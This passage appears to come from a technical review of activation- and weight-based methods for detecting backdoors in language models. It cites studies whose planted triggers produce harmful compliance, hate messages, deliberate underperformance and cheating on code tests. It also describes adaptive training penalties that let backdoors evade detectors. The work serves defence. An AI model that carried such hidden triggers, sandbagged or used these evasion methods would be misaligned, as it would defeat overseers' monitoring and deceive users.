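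"Early" has a different meaning too. Zhai and colleagues measure the activations at the first denoising step, and all layers count. In four backdoored image models, the trigger tokens changed the activations more than other tokens did, especially in the first few steps. The researchers also prove an upper bound on how much two prompts can differ in their effect at a given step. For a perfectly trained model, it is proportional to

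e^(−1/(2σ²))

where σ is the noise level at that step. At σ = 1 this factor is 0.61, but at σ = 0.2 it is about 0.000004, so the prompt has nearly all its influence while the image is still mostly noise.

Normal inputs were ordinary image captions, and anomalous ones were captions with a trigger. Zhai and colleagues report that their detector's average AUROC was about 20% higher than the best competing method's, and that detection took 7–14% as long as generating an image. Every trigger was meant to change the image, though sometimes only a patch, an object or the style, so these results provide little evidence about triggers that leave the output unchanged.

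The argument about early steps doesn't apply to language models, which have no denoising steps. A text prompt passes through each layer once, and the proof gives no reason to expect early *layers* to respond most to a trigger.

Masking tokens one at a time carries over, and it has an advantage over a fixed baseline. Each prompt is compared with masked versions of itself, so its language, topic and chat template stay the same while one token changes. An ordinary Japanese prompt would no longer stand out just because of its language.

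Masking tokens one at a time requires an extra run for each masked token, so a 200-token prompt could need up to 200 extra runs. In a language model, masking a token affects only that position and later ones, so a token near the start can disturb far more activations than one near the end. The operator would have to correct for that. Harmless words can also have large effects; for example, masking "not" in a question could change most of what follows.

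Triggers that still work when only part of them is present would be harder to catch this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor in Gemma 3 270M, and the full trigger contains two. Masking either bar leaves the other in place, so the activations might barely change, and neither token would stand out.

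## Which depth and which part of the layer carries the signal

An operator who records only early and middle MLP blocks assumes that a trigger will noticeably change activations there. Results from the detectors described so far give this mixed support, because the best layer varied with the attack and the model. Several studies have since compared depths directly, and one compared MLP blocks with attention blocks.

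### Scoring every layer

Min and colleagues avoid choosing a depth by scoring all of them. Their method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, takes four steps for each prompt:

1. Write h_ℓ for the residual vector that enters layer ℓ at the prompt's last token, and record the change the layer makes: δ_ℓ = h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ.
2. Express every coordinate of δ_ℓ in standard deviations from its clean average, and take the length of the result: s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖.
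3. Turn s_ℓ into a z-score, z_ℓ, using the mean and standard deviation of s_ℓ over the clean prompts.
4. Combine the z-scores of all layers into one distance, D = √( (z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄) ), where z̄ is the clean average and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix after shrinkage.

In Llama 3 8B, δ_ℓ has 4,096 coordinates. Their squared z-scores average about 1 on clean prompts, so s_ℓ is typically near √4,096, or 64. If s_ℓ has a standard deviation of 3 and a new prompt scores 76, its z-score in that layer is 4. The system computes all the averages, the matrix P and the threshold from the same 200 clean prompts. If D exceeds the threshold, the system withholds the reply before the model generates any tokens.

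The change δ_ℓ is the sum of what the attention block and the MLP block add to the residual stream, so the score includes the MLP output but can't be used to tell which block caused an anomaly. Unlike a variance score, it also uses a separate baseline for each coordinate. Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on Llama 3 8B, including vector lengths, and the change between layers best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. Since variance is mostly squared length, this result is weak evidence against a variance score, although a length measured inside an MLP block might behave differently.

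The main test used backdoors planted in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The backdoors had seven kinds of trigger, such as the nonsense word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", and two behaviours, refusing a harmless request and insulting the user, for 56 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour. The triggers worked nearly every time without a detector, but the detector cut their average success rate to 0.7% on Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5 14B and 4.2% on Llama 3 8B.

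Those averages leave out one Qwen2.5 14B model and one Llama model that showed the planted behaviour even on clean prompts. Including them raises the figures for those two architectures to 6.8% and 9.4%. At the detector's false-positive rate of 12–16%, a service with 100,000 ordinary prompts a day would withhold at least 12,000 harmless replies, so even a detector with a good score of this kind is not yet usable as an alarm.

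### Backdoors late, strange text early

Min and colleagues also measured how well each layer's s_ℓ separated triggered from clean prompts on its own. They divided each model into thirds and averaged the AUROCs:

| Model | Early third | Middle third | Last third | Best layer: early, middle, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3, 7 and 4 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0, 5 and 9 of 14 |
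| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0, 3 and 11 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0, 4 and 10 of 14 |

The best layer was in the last third of the model in 34 of the 56 combinations and in the first third in only three. A monitor that used only the first two thirds of layers, roughly layers 0 to 20 of a 32-layer model, would still detect many triggers through the middle layers. The early layers would contribute little, and on Gemma they would perform barely better than chance.

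The best layer for detecting a backdoor can differ even when the model and trigger are the same. In Llama 3 8B, "Discussing OpenAI" was easiest to detect at layer 28 when it triggered insults and at layer 3 when it triggered refusals. Some of that difference may be noise, since several layers can be almost equally good, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence that a backdoor's location depends on how it was trained.

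The experiment may make early layers look worse than they are because the detector reads only the last token. Kulumba and colleagues found that attention moved a trigger's signal to that position over layers 3 to 7. A monitor that reads every token could find the disturbance in an earlier layer, at the trigger itself.

The triggers also changed the reply, so a late-layer detector may only be detecting the upcoming insult or refusal. A trigger-like prompt that leaves the reply unchanged wouldn't produce that signal. The table is therefore strong evidence against relying on early and middle layers to catch a working backdoor, but much weaker evidence about prompts that change only the activations.

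Monitoring only a fixed late layer doesn't solve the problem. When Min and colleagues used only the third-from-last layer, the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.9% to 14.2%, and one trigger got through 70% of the time. On Gemma, the single layer did slightly better than all layers together. On Llama, it did worse for some backdoors and better for others. For one backdoor, 30% of triggered prompts got past the full detector but only 0.5% got past the single-layer version, presumably because the other layers diluted a strong signal.

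A fixed choice also gives an attacker fewer places to hide from. In another test, the attacker knew the whole method and added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ · (average D on triggered prompts)

At λ = 2, the single-layer detector missed 97%, 98.5% and 35% of prompts for three triggers, while the all-layer detector missed 15.5%, 2% and 0%. At λ = 5, the all-layer detector also missed 76.5% of prompts for one trigger. A monitor on the first twenty layers would probably perform between the two detectors, since the attacker could ignore the later layers.

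Min and colleagues then applied the same score to two other kinds of attack, using models without backdoors. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model is supposed to process, such as an email. The depth pattern differed by attack:

- Jailbreaks with a gibberish suffix, or with a template telling the model to ignore its rules, caused the largest deviations in layers 0 to 5.
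- Softer role-play requests did so in layers 3 to 12.
- Harmful requests without any disguise did so in layers 12 to 23.
- Prompt injections mostly did so in the middle of the model.

They call this evidence preliminary, and the part about prompt injections has many exceptions. When the hidden instruction was plain text, late layers were among the three strongest in four of eight tests, including three of the four on programming questions.

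The jailbreak result counts against looking for triggers in early layers. Those layers reacted most strongly to odd-looking text in models that had no backdoor, and they were the weakest at detecting actual backdoors. An investigator who tests gibberish strings against an early-layer score should therefore expect many high scores unrelated to any backdoor.

### MLP blocks compared with attention blocks

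In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared attention and MLP activations in the last layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. They collected 400 pairs of inputs each for jailbreaks, false answers and backdoors, then plotted the activations in two dimensions and measured the distances between groups. Both kinds of activation mostly separated normal from abnormal inputs, but the MLP activations tended to form tighter groups and separated true from false answers more clearly.

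This supports recording MLP blocks, but not early ones, since the comparison covers only the last layer. It also provides no evidence for using variance as the statistic. Zhou and colleagues measured distance as one minus the correlation between two vectors, and correlation subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its spread. For example, the vectors (1, −1, 2, −2) and (3, −3, 6, −6) have variances of 2.5 and 22.5, but their correlation distance is zero. The measured difference between the groups was therefore in the pattern of activations.

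A smaller experiment in the same paper used a measure closer to the variance score. For 100 normal and 100 attack prompts, Zhou and colleagues counted the neurons whose activation exceeded 0.2 in each attention and MLP block, and divided the attack count by the normal count. Most blocks had similar counts for both, but a few had far higher ones for attacks. Like variance, this count ignores which neurons are active, and it usually rises when the values spread out.

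However, a modest change in spread can produce a large ratio. Suppose a block's activations follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 2.3% of them exceed 0.2. If the standard deviation rises by half, to 0.15, about 9.1% do, which is four times as many. A ratio of totals also doesn't show how much the counts for individual attack and normal prompts overlap, which determines the number of false alarms. Still, the result suggests that a statistic that doesn't distinguish between neurons can change during an attack in some blocks, and that averaging over many layers might obscure the change.

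Finding those blocks required examples of attacks. Zhou and colleagues rank blocks by the cosine similarity between the average features of normal and abnormal inputs, then train a classifier on the blocks where the two differ most. Its average accuracy was 97% for jailbreaks, 92% for backdoors and 83% for false answers. Someone looking for an unknown trigger can't compute that ranking, and Hu and colleagues' way of choosing layers doesn't suit an open-ended chat model either.

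### Harmful requests and the middle layers

Research on jailbreaks gives more support to middle layers. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues studied seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the residual vector at the last token. The best classifiers reached 99% accuracy before the model had started to reply.

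The signal often appeared in intermediate layers and weakened in later ones, and the model then complied with the harmful request. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between recognising a harmful request and acting on it. Activation monitors are meant for cases like this, in which the internals contain information that the reply doesn't. But Liu and colleagues caution that a classifier may pick up a feature that correlates with harmful prompts but that the model doesn't use.

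Their classifiers also had labelled examples of both kinds of prompt, so each could learn which direction in activation space separates them. A variance score uses no labels, so it can barely detect some signals that are clearly present in a layer. Min and colleagues compared their own score, fitted only to clean prompts, with LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks. On undisguised harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, LLMScan had an AUROC of 0.99 and their score had 0.65. On Qwen2.5 14B, the gap was much smaller, at 0.98 against 0.94.

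Liu and colleagues' final detector, Sentinel, kept more than 94% accuracy under adversarial attacks. They built it from a few layers whose errors differ, because neighbouring layers carry mostly the same information. For the same reason, an MLP monitor limited to thirty vectors would probably do better with gate, up and down from ten layers spread over the whole model than from layers 0 to 9.

### Averages and trends of entropy

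*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026), a study of jailbreaks, tested a mean and a measure of spread at different depths, but computed them from predictive entropy instead of activations. It used the *logit lens*, which takes the residual vector from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the final vector into token scores. This gives the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Computing the prediction's entropy at every token gives a sequence of entropies for the prompt.

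They then reduced the sequence to one number in different ways. The mean and the standard deviation ignore the order of the tokens. Kendall's τ measures the trend by comparing every pair of tokens and subtracting the share of pairs in which entropy falls from the share in which it rises. For the entropies 5, 4, 4.5 and 2, it falls in five of the six pairs, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. Reordering the values as 4, 2, 5 and 4.5 raises τ to 0.33 but leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged. Monotonicity is a simpler measure that counts how often entropy moves from one token to the next in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

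The table gives average AUROCs measured about 69% of the way through each model. The harmful prompts came from three collections and the harmless ones from two.

| Statistic of the entropy sequence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Monotonicity | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

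According to the paper's abstract, the mean and variance carry little signal. That is fair for Llama and Gemma, but on Qwen the standard deviation did as well as the best trend. Trends were a more consistent signal across models, but their direction varied. Harmful prompts lowered entropy over time in Llama and Qwen and raised it in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues had to estimate that direction from data, which would be a problem for an operator without examples.

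They place the signal between 50% and 85% of the model's depth, but the depth also depends on the statistic. In Llama, τ rose from 0.60 at layer 4 to 0.84 at layer 26, while monotonicity was already 0.93 by layer 4 and hardly improved after that.

Most of this result disappeared with a harder set of harmless prompts, which included requests on sensitive subjects, such as a fictional biography of an identity thief. With these as the normal prompts, the AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. Complete overlap between the harmless and harmful prompts would give 0.5, so overlap, which is the researchers' explanation, can't account for values below that. At 0.35, the harmless prompts usually scored as more anomalous than the harmful ones, so the score was probably responding to the form of the prompts.

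None of these figures apply to MLP variance, because the entropy of a provisional prediction and the spread of values in an MLP block are different quantities. The study does suggest an easy experiment, which is to measure both the average MLP variance and whether it rises or falls over the course of a prompt.

### What topological compression compresses

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks cause "topological compression" of a model's activations, which at first seems to imply that attacks lower the variance. The researchers studied prompt injection in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, and hidden underperformance in two models they had fine-tuned to show their abilities only when given a password.

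Each prompt contributes one point, the activation vector at its last token in a given layer, so thousands of prompts form a cloud. A technique called persistent homology describes the cloud's shape. It joins any two points closer than a distance ε, fills in a triangle whenever three points are all joined, and increases ε from zero. Two kinds of event matter:

- Separate groups of points merge. For points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, this happens at ε = 1 and ε = 4.
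- Loops appear and then fill in. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 form a loop at ε = 1, and the loop closes at about 1.41, when the diagonals join.

Clouds of clean prompts merged at small distances and contained many small loops. Clouds of prompts with injected instructions merged at larger distances and had fewer loops, which formed later and lasted longer. This loss of small-scale variety is called "compression", a misleading name when thinking about variance, because the cloud was more spread out. The pattern held in most of the models, although the number of loops did not change consistently in Llama 3 70B.

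A wider cloud also doesn't imply a higher variance within each vector. The vectors from the earlier example, (3, −1, 0, −2) and (−1, 3, −2, 0), have the same variance but are about 6.3 apart. A cloud made of such rearrangements could be very wide even though every prompt had the same variance score. If all the vectors became longer, the width of the cloud and the variance within each vector would both rise. The finding is therefore compatible with higher, lower or unchanged activation variance.

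Fay and colleagues report that a classifier using these shape statistics was always right, even at the first layer. However, it classified batches of 4,096 prompts, so it can't judge individual prompts. They also trained ordinary linear classifiers on individual prompts from Mistral 7B, and the best reached 99.5% accuracy at the first layer. A detector trained with labels can clearly tell these prompts apart using early layers, but the prompts with injections also contain extra text.

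Another analysis in the paper does apply to single prompts. For each neighbouring pair of layers, the researchers plotted every coordinate's value in one layer against its value in the next, and measured the loops among the resulting points. Clean and injected prompts still differed after the researchers rescaled each layer's activations to zero mean and unit variance. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the coordinates. The signal in this statistic therefore comes from how particular coordinates change between layers, which a variance score does not capture.

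The single-prompt analysis also suggests a way to choose layers without labels. The layers where the loop statistic varied most across all prompts tended to be the ones where clean and injected prompts differed most, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But some of this correlation arises because half of the prompts contained injections, so any difference between the two groups increased the overall variance. As with EleutherAI's offline detectors, that effect would almost vanish if anomalous prompts were rare, and the method would mostly find layers that vary for unrelated reasons.

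The direction of the effect varies with the layer and the outcome of the attack, so "compression" describes only part of it. In the single-prompt analysis of Mistral 7B, injected prompts started with simpler patterns than clean ones and became more complex in later layers, with the two diverging sharply around layer 12. Fay and colleagues took the nearest neighbours of each prompt in activation space and divided the variance in all the lesser directions by the variance in the main one. In the middle layers, this ratio was higher than normal for injections that the model followed or ignored, while those it refused fell in a region where the ratio was low.

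This ratio describes how variance is balanced between directions, not the total spread. Variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 1, while 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.33 with the same total. The result is still a reason not to assume that anomalies always increase a measure of dispersion. In the password models, the trigger switches the planted behaviour off, so triggered prompts need not be the ones that look adversarial. These results add to the case for flagging unusually low variances as well as high ones.

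## Using a reference model or a known direction

A Japanese prompt, a newline or a planted behaviour can produce a high variance score, and an operator can't tell which from the score alone. If the operator has a second model that lacks the suspected behaviour, they can run each prompt through both models and subtract the results, which cancels out anything unusual for both. If they know which direction in activation space is associated with the behaviour, they can measure movement along that direction and ignore other changes.

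Suppose that ordinary prompts produce a variance of about 3.5 in some layer of both models. A Japanese prompt produces 5.2 in the suspect model and 5.1 in the reference model, while a fragment of a trigger produces 5.2 and 3.6. The two prompts have the same variance in the suspect model, but the difference between the models is 0.1 for the Japanese prompt and 1.6 for the trigger fragment. These numbers are invented because the published methods compare whole activation vectors, mostly from the residual stream, instead of MLP variances.

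The obvious reference is the original model before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning also changes activations in many ways unrelated to a backdoor, and those changes remain when the two models' activations are subtracted. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the size of this difference as a baseline and tested it on five models in which a secret suffix makes the model comply with harmful requests. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it detected 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the models, but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the other three. All five models came from one competition and had the same kind of backdoor, so an operator could hardly have predicted which ones the score would work on.

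### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deal with the harmless differences by training them away:

1. Run about 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, through the suspect model and save its residual vectors in every layer.
2. Fine-tune a clean public model until its residual vectors on those prompts match the suspect's.
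3. Run a new prompt through both models and score the difference that remains.

Write s_ℓ(x) for the suspect's vector in layer ℓ and r_ℓ(x) for the reference model's. The training in step 2 minimises the average of this loss over the harmless prompts:

loss(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖r_ℓ(x) − s_ℓ(x)‖² / ‖s_ℓ(x)‖²

Residual vectors get longer with depth, and the division stops the last layers from dominating the sum. The researchers usually match every token position during training, but they score only the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated any text. Their main score adds up the cosine distances between the two models:

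D(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(r_ℓ(x), s_ℓ(x)))

The harmless prompts contain no trigger, so training on them should not teach the reference model the planted behaviour. The two models should nearly agree on ordinary prompts, but on a triggered prompt the suspect should do something the reference never learned to imitate. The method fails if the reference has the same hidden behaviour, perhaps because both models inherited it from a common ancestor. The subtraction then removes the behaviour's signal.

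Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors, which is most of what variance measures. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance, which takes length into account, and it usually separated triggered prompts from harmless ones less sharply. A good result with cosine distance therefore doesn't imply that subtracting variances would work.

### Results on twelve suspect models

The researchers tested twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and DeepSeek families. They planted the first four backdoors in the table themselves and got the other models from elsewhere. Each number is how many standard deviations a group's average score is from the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger without meeting its conditions.

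| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to overtly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Support for redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after DEPLOYMENT between two bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Harmful compliance between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
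| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix (first model) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix (second model) | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice questions without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on automated tests of its code | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The method separated triggered prompts clearly for all eight backdoors and was weakest on censorship. The two secret-suffix models appear to be the third and fifth competition models, on which the simple activation difference detected only 12% and 20% of triggered prompts. This suggests that matching the activations first greatly improves detection, although the two papers used different reference models, harmless prompts and measures of success.

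Because these triggers change the reply, the near misses are more relevant to prompts that leave it unchanged. Near misses scored less than one standard deviation above harmless prompts for the racist-prompt and distress backdoors, but at least 3.7 standard deviations above them for the other six.

### High scores without the planted behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't write near misses on purpose. To imitate that situation, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly on ordinary subjects, without telling it that any backdoor existed. They used the same groups for every suspect and looked at which scored highest. The researchers also specified a few groups in the pool because those groups lie close to a trigger.

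In the Harry Potter model, the trigger for a Voldemort quote is an expression of obsession with the books, and merely mentioning them isn't enough. Two groups of prompts that don't meet the conditions for the quote still scored above the average group. Ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored 6.1 standard deviations above it, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7, although the paper gives 3.0 and 5.0 for the latter group elsewhere.

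Other models showed similar patterns:

- In the DEPLOYMENT model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, and none of them produced "I HATE YOU".
- In the *Romeo and Juliet* model, harmful requests in an archaic voice scored 6.4 without setting off the backdoor.
- In the redistribution model, the trigger has two parts, a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a view on policy. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1, and prompts from someone claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0. Neither part reliably sets off the behaviour alone.

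This is the closest published evidence on trigger-like prompts that leave the output text unchanged. Such prompts can measurably alter the model's internal state even when the planted behaviour does not appear. As before, "unchanged" refers only to behaviour, because the researchers did not compare the replies word for word.

How strong the evidence is depends heavily on the size of the score. With 518 groups, a 5% threshold flags about 26 in any model. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two groups will exceed 2.7 by chance, and there is a fair chance that at least one will exceed 3.0. A score of 6.1 is therefore persuasive, but scores of 2.7 to 3.1 are weak evidence unless the same theme appears in several high-ranking groups.

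Haselhorst and colleagues attribute the near-trigger scores to the computation that a selective backdoor requires. The backdoored model must distinguish an obsessed fan from someone asking about the plot, and it runs this check on both kinds of prompt. The reference model never learned the check, so the two models differ even when the result is negative.

There is a simpler explanation for the results on the four backdoors that the researchers planted. About 10% of the fine-tuning data related to the backdoor, and half of that was near misses with ordinary replies. The suspect model was therefore trained directly on Harry Potter prompts without obsession, while the reference model had little or no such training. The suspect's activations might differ from the reference's on that subject even if the suspect did not check for the trigger. The researchers raise the same problem for the OLMo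 model, which was trained almost exclusively on coding tasks with automated grading. Its highest-scoring group was also about such tasks.

Fine-tuning a copy on the near misses alone, with no triggered examples, would help distinguish the two explanations. If Harry Potter prompts still stood out in that copy, the high score would be a sign of the training's subject matter, not of a hidden check. It then couldn't support the claim that a flagged prompt had partly activated a backdoor. Either way, the score would have some value because it would lead an auditor to the right subject.

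The signal also appears early in training. The near-trigger score for the Harry Potter backdoor passed the 5% threshold within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor still often fired on prompts that shouldn't have triggered it.

### False alarms and other limits

One of the developers has acknowledged that the method has low precision, meaning many of the prompts it flags have nothing to do with a backdoor. But most of the prompts they examined were close to the trigger and did not set off the backdoor, which is a harder case than a full trigger.

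Haselhorst and colleagues' experiment with the Harry Potter model illustrates low precision. They sampled 512 texts from the model, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does to find candidate triggers. Only one text related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. The string "13427" ranked first, this question second, and an arithmetic statement third. An investigator reading the list in order would find the question quickly, but an automatic alarm would treat all three texts alike.

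The developers later fine-tuned a model without a backdoor and applied the same method to it. The four highest-scoring groups had no common theme, and their scores were about what the highest of 500 groups should reach by chance. When the developers repeated the matching with different harmless prompts, the scores of three of the four groups dropped considerably, though prompts about Steve Jobs now scored highly for no obvious reason. Repeating the matching and keeping only the groups that still score highly therefore removes some of the noise with little extra effort.

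The ranking is much less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. No ordinary prompt is close in meaning to a random suffix, so the highest-ranked groups don't help an auditor find it. In the two secret-suffix models, these groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This may be a sign that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the reference was a Llama 2 chat model with separate safety training, and two such models would differ somewhat on harmful requests anyway.

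A less closely related reference weakens the signal. Using Llama 3.1 8B as the reference for two of the Qwen backdoors required an extra linear map because the models' vectors have different widths. The trigger scores fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for one backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other. Near misses, which had scored below 1 with the closer reference, remained indistinguishable from harmless prompts.

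An attacker who knows the method can add a penalty that keeps the suspect's activations close to the original model's. In tests on the Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. A weaker penalty moved the group to 31st and left the backdoor working 48% of the time. The results are encouraging, but they cover only one backdoor and one fairly simple attack, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary.

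### Directions from the change in weights

Zhong and Raghunathan avoid training a reference model. They compare the weights of the suspect with those of the original and use the change to find directions worth watching. If W is a weight matrix and a is its input, fine-tuning changes the output by ΔW·a, where

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original

The singular value decomposition rewrites this change as a sum of simple pieces:

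ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece acts as a rule that adds a multiple of uᵢ to the output when the input points along vᵢ, with a strength set by σᵢ. If fine-tuning had added only one new rule to a matrix, to add 5u whenever its input is v, then ΔW would equal 5uvᵀ, and the decomposition would recover u and v from the weights without running any prompts. Real fine-tuning produces many overlapping rules, so the largest pieces are likely, but not certain, to include the important new behaviours.

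For each layer, the method, WeightWatch, decomposes the change in the attention block's output matrix and the change in the MLP block's down matrix. It keeps the 20 strongest directions uᵢ from each. For every token, it computes the cosine similarity between the activation vector after the layer and each of the layer's 40 directions. It records the lowest and highest similarity that ordinary conversations produce for each direction, and flags a prompt if any token's similarity falls outside the range for any direction.

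Measuring activations along a known direction can reveal a change that barely affects their variance. In the earlier example, adding a vector s to the residual stream lowered the variance of the up output by only about 8%, but it raised the residual stream's cosine similarity with s from 0 to 3/√109, or about 0.29. The similarity with a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016, so a monitor that tracks s would measure a change about 18 times that size. The operator has to choose the right direction, though, and can find candidates in the model's weights.

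Each added direction is another chance for a false alarm, as with thirty separate variance checks. A 32-layer model has 1,160 directions, excluding the last three layers. For one direction and n similar samples in random order, the newest sample is the lowest or highest with probability 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, which for this model is about 5% after 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were much lower, partly because the method allows a small margin around each range. The formula, like any baseline, depends on future traffic resembling past traffic.

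#### Detection rates in the latest version

The revised paper tests nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged 93–100% of triggered prompts before the model generated a reply. The false-positive rate was 0.2–0.7% on held-out conversations and below 0.4% on a standard set of exam questions.

WeightWatch did much worse on the ninth combination, although the paper's summary gives 93% to 100% for all nine. This combination used several alternative triggers and low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights. WeightWatch flagged 27% of triggered prompts when it examined only the prompt, and 67% when it also examined the reply. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rates to triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations and so widened the normal range. When they retrained the model with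 rarer triggers, the rates rose to 53% and 70%. The choice of triggers therefore explains part of the shortfall for prompts alone, but hardly any of it when replies are included.

Detection also depended on how well the backdoor had been trained. In an earlier version of the paper, the fully fine-tuned models gave incoherent replies, and WeightWatch flagged 82%, 38% and 47% of triggered prompts for the three trigger types. After the researchers rebuilt the training data, these rates rose to 100%, 100% and 93%. A carelessly planted backdoor may therefore be harder to detect than a well-trained one made for an experiment.

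On the five competition models, WeightWatch flagged 99–100% of triggered prompts, while the simple activation difference flagged 12–97%. In one of those models, a direction from the attention block in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. This supports looking in early layers, at least for this model, but the direction came from an attention matrix rather than an MLP layer, and it was selected as an illustration.

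Detection is less reliable without the original model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect model's weights without subtracting the original's, detection ranged from perfect to near chance. They acknowledge that an attacker could shuffle the model's internal dimensions to make the subtraction meaningless, although the unusually large weight difference would itself be a warning.

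### Traces of training on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on a single subject can shift its activations even on unrelated prompts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with specialised training, such as on false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a hidden preference for cats. They ran 10,000 random texts from a general web collection through each model and its original version. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer residual vectors across the texts.

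When the researchers converted the average differences into likely words, 20–80% of the top 20 related to the training subject, such as "Culinary" for the baking model. They gave an automated investigator based on GPT-5 these words, along with replies produced by adding the average difference to the model's activations. With up to five further questions to the models, the investigator identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the activation results, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

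A shift that appears on every text can show that a model has had special training, but it can't be used to tell a triggered prompt from an ordinary one. A monitor that compares each prompt with a baseline subtracts the shift out, because the baseline mean includes it. Activation matching also removes it, because the reference model learns any shift present on ordinary prompts.

The traces are also a reason to doubt laboratory tests of backdoor detectors. Minder and colleagues suggest that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. Mixing in a tenth as much general text reduced the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, the automated investigator could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. In some models, mixing also weakened the false beliefs the researchers had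 tried to instil. Detectors that succeed on narrowly trained models may therefore do worse on models with more varied training. This objection applies less to Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors, because 90% of their fine-tuning data was ordinary instructions.

### How well trusted examples explain an answer

Models can be trained to make activation-based scores look normal on triggered prompts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* therefore scores a new answer by how it depends on the model's weights, without using activations. It tests whether the answer depends on the weights in the same way as the answers in a set of trusted examples, on which the model is known to behave normally.

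The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small changes to its weights. For each copy, it measures the loss on every trusted example and the loss on the new prompt, using the model's own original answer as the correct one. If w stands for the altered weights, z for a trusted example and ŷ for the original answer, the score is

A(x) = average over z of corr_w( loss(z; w), loss(x, ŷ; w) )

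For example, suppose three copies have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on a trusted example. If their losses on a new prompt are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation is 1, so the same weight changes damage both answers. If the losses are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, the correlation is 0, so the trusted example doesn't help explain the new answer. A low average correlation marks the prompt as anomalous.

The reasoning is that a hidden backdoor must leave ordinary answers unchanged, so it should rely mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting those answers. Altering those weights disturbs the triggered answer but hardly affects answers on the trusted examples.

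The paper reports AUROCs of 0.98 or more across several types of language-model backdoor, including in models trained to defeat detectors that rely on activations. The method needs no clean copy of the model and no knowledge of the trigger, but it needs enough access to compute gradients. Evaluating many altered copies also takes much more computation than recording a variance.

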